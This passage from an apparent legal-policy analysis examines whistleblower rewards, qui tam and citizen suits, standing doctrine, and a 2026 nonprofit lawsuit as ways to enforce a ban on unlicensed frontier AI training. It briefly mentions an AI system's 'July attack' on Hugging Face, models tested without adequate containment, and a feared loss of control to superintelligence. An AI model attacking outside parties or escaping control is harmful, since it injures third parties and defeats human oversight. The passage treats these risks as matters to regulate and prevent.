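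Recoveries under the Act reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Seyfarth. About $5.3 billion came from qui tam matters, and relators filed a record 1,297 suits. These totals don't show how much of the fraud the government would have found by itself.

The False Claims Act covers false claims for government money, so it would not cover a company that secretly trained a superintelligence and sold nothing to the government. It might cover a developer that sold a model to the Pentagon while falsely certifying that it had obeyed the ban. The licensing statute would need its own whistleblower reward for violations the Act doesn't cover.

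### One hundred days at a million dollars a day

Suppose Larkspur trains a model without a licence for 100 days, and a court fines it $1 million a day, the minimum in S. 2938. If an engineer's tip led to the case and Larkspur paid in full, SEC-style rules would give the engineer between $10 million and $30 million.

The engineer can't count on that money. If reporting would cost her $5 million in future pay and shares, and she cares only about money, she will report only if

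p × A > $5 million,

where A is the award and p is the chance of getting it. With an award of $10 million she needs a chance better than one in two. With $30 million, one in six is enough.

A daily fine also rewards her for waiting. If she reports on day 10 and Larkspur stops, the fine is $10 million and her share is $1 million to $3 million. By day 100, a run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 chips would already have finished. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025, but an AI statute should go further and reverse the incentive, for example by paying the most to someone who reports within a week of learning about the run and less for each week after that.

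### When there is no fine to share

A percentage of the fine is a poor reward for the most valuable tips. If the agency halts an illegal run on its second day, there may be hardly any fine. Sending the chief executive to prison brings in no money. An insolvent company may pay nothing, and one that a court dissolves may have little left after paying its creditors. In finance, one whistleblower described in the SEC's report helped investigators understand complicated transactions and saved them significant time, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing when it made its final order.

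A separate fund could reward whistleblowers even when no one pays a fine, provided Congress also changed how awards are calculated. The SEC pays awards from a central fund, which held $318.5 million in September 2025, but each award is a share of what violators pay in the whistleblower's own case or related ones. An AI fund should instead pay fixed amounts for results, such as $5 million for information that stops an unlicensed training run and $20 million for information that exposes a prohibited system.

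Nuclear law has a precedent for whistleblower rewards. Since 1955 the government has been able to pay up to $500,000 for original information that leads it to an illegal atomic weapon or illegal nuclear material in the United States. The reward doesn't depend on a fine.

A $500,000 charge on each licensed run would raise $20 million a year from 40 runs, and would be less than 0.4% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations. Two large awards in one year could empty the award fund, so Congress should let it borrow from the Treasury.

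### Whether rewards raise detection

In a 2010 study, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where qui tam suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The comparison suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care differs from other industries in many ways. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

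Later researchers found better comparisons. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used court rulings that made qui tam suits more or less rewarding in different parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which is some evidence that rewards do not mainly attract bad cases. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to the SEC's reward programme with companies already exposed to similar state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

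Rewards can also discourage reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) gave more than 2,000 employees descriptions of misconduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, offering money did little to increase reporting, and a small reward could make it less likely. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe may therefore mainly need protection and an official who will listen, while a large award might persuade a less worried colleague. All these studies concern ordinary corporate misconduct, which leaves financial records, so any estimate of the effect in an AI laboratory is a guess.

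### Citizen suits

An outsider without useful information can't collect a whistleblower award, but may still want to enforce the law when the agency won't. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets "any person" sue a company that violates an emission limit, or sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

The plaintiff must usually give the EPA, the state and the company 60 days' notice before suing. If the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, the citizen can't bring a separate suit but may join a federal one. A judge can order the company to comply and impose civil penalties, which go to the government. The plaintiff can recover legal costs but gets no share of the penalty.

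| | SEC reward | Qui tam suit | Clean Air Act citizen suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | SEC | Relator, unless the government takes over | Private person or group |
| Initial wait | None | At least 60 days under seal | Usually 60 days after notice |
| Payment | 10% to 30% of sanctions collected | Usually 15% to 30% of the recovery | Legal costs only |
| Must the person have been injured? | No | No | Yes |

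A sixty-day wait before suing is too long for AI, because a training run of 10^26 operations would be almost two-thirds finished by then. The Clean Air Act already waives the wait for violations of certain EPA orders. An AI statute could also waive it for suits against a company that defies a stop order, and require only 48 hours' notice for any other illegal run in progress. Suits against the agency may be more useful than suits against companies, because they could force a reluctant administrator to issue a stop order that the statute required.

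### Who can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Congress can write a statute that allows "any person" to sue, but the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show a concrete and personal injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court could probably remedy it. The case concerned American support for foreign projects that threatened endangered animals. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had visited the habitats and hoped to return but had no definite plans, so the Court held that they lacked standing (the right to bring the case).

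The Court was more generous to plaintiffs in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). A waste treatment plant in South Carolina had put too much mercury into a river 489 times. The plaintiffs couldn't prove that the mercury had damaged the river, but people living nearby had stopped fishing and swimming there because they reasonably feared the pollution. The Court held that this was enough of an injury to sue, and that penalties would remedy it by deterring further violations.

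A person who fears superintelligence could cite *Laidlaw*, but the mercury in that case was already in a particular river, and a future loss of control has no such location. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes the claim harder. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court allowed damages only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses, because a risk of harm alone didn't entitle the rest to money. But it accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can support a request for an injunction.

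Large groups sometimes use statistics to show standing. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit accepted that a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical might give each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The environmental group had nearly 500,000 members, so two or more would probably get it. The same calculation fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone at once, because the members share a single risk. If that risk is 1 in 200,000, the chance that at least one of 500,000 members is harmed is also 1 in 200,000, compared with about 92% if each member faced the same risk independently.

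The best plaintiffs would therefore be companies or people that an AI system has already harmed. Hugging Face could show a concrete injury from the July attack, but to get an injunction it would also have to show that another attack was likely. Waiting for such a plaintiff is unsatisfactory because the law is meant to prevent the first disaster.

Qui tam offers a way to meet the standing requirement. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a relator, the private person who sues on the government's behalf, has standing because Congress has assigned the relator part of the government's claim. Congress could likewise give an AI whistleblower a share of the civil penalties. A court might distinguish *Stevens*, because an unlicensed training run may not cost the government money the way fraud does.

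### The constitutional attack on qui tam

Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, brought a qui tam suit accusing her employer and others of overcharging Medicare. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle dismissed it and became the first federal judge to hold the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions unconstitutional. She reasoned that a person who brings a qui tam suit uses the government's power to enforce the law, and so must be appointed as an officer of the United States. Her ruling drew on doubts that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had expressed, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

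On 1 September 2026 a unanimous panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated her decision. It held that relators aren't officers because they don't hold a "continuing position established by law", as Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains. Four other appeals courts had already upheld the provisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

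Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that the panel sent the case back to Judge Mizelle to decide whether the qui tam provisions violate the clauses that give the president executive power and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Defendants have raised the same arguments in at least two other appeals. *Trump v. Slaughter* may help them, since they can argue that if the president must be able to fire every commissioner, the law can't let relators sue for the government when he has no power to fire them. The government can reply that it may take over a qui tam suit and ask the court to dismiss it.

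A drafter who wants to avoid this risk should rely mainly on SEC-style rewards, which leave every decision to sue with the government. The statute could also allow qui tam suits in cases the government neglects, and provide that if a court strikes down that provision, the relator can still claim a reward.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

Four nonprofits are seeking a court-ordered ban without any federal statute. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best at the time of filing. They also want an order that would stop AI systems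 from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's share-offering documents, which warn that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but they don't make the research illegal.

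California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, and argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. No statute forbids either of those two practices, so a judge would have to find that they are a nuisance or unfair, and then decide what "more capable" means without an agency to run the tests. An order against the defendants would also leave every other developer free to continue.

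Standing is easier to establish in this case than it would be in federal court. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). California requires a private plaintiff under this law to have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court counted staff time that a doctors' association had spent countering an insurer's policy as such a loss. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), holding that a group can't gain standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

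Three days later, California sued OpenAI under the same law, as the California Attorney General announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state doesn't have to show lost money, and it can seek civil penalties. Its case is also narrower. The state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A judge could order better containment on those facts without deciding whether anyone may build superintelligence.

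No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November. A federal ban would give later plaintiffs a specific violation to allege. Because California's law can treat violations of federal statutes as grounds for suit, it might allow private suits over the ban in state courts. Judges there could interpret "superintelligence" differently from the federal court that Congress had chosen. The statute should therefore expressly allow or forbid such suits.

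### False reports, leaked secrets and rivals

Rewards attract worthless tips as well as good ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. If an AI agency got 27,000 tips and spent an hour on each, it would need about 15 of the 94 examiners estimated earlier to work on them full time. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five that year. An AI agency should be able to do the same and to ignore bulk submissions.

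A malicious tip could do more damage than a worthless one by halting a lawful training run, and a tipster abroad may not fear prosecution for lying. Officials should check a tip against the training logs before they stop a run, unless the danger is immediate.

The law should also keep people from profiting from their own crimes. The SEC reduced four awards in fiscal 2025 because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or gained from it. A research director who planned an illegal run shouldn't collect $20 million for reporting it, but a junior engineer who followed orders and then came forward should probably receive some award.

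Secrets are a harder problem because good evidence often contains them. Since 2016 federal law has protected people from trade secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An AI statute should extend this to reports of serious danger, but it should never protect someone who copies a model's weights, because a second copy creates the risk that the law is meant to prevent. The whistleblower can give the agency the file's location and hash, and inspectors can then seize the file. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act allows reports to any member of Congress, whose office may have nowhere safe to keep secret technical evidence, so Congress should set up a secure channel for it.

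Competitors have the strongest motive to misuse citizen suits, for the same reasons they might intervene in a licence case, and the Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue, including companies. Congress could let competitors send evidence to the agency but bar them from suing unless Larkspur's system had harmed them directly. In other suits, a judge could allow only independent experts to see technical evidence. The government should also review every settlement, as it can under the Clean Air Act, so that nobody can threaten a suit and then drop it for a private payment.
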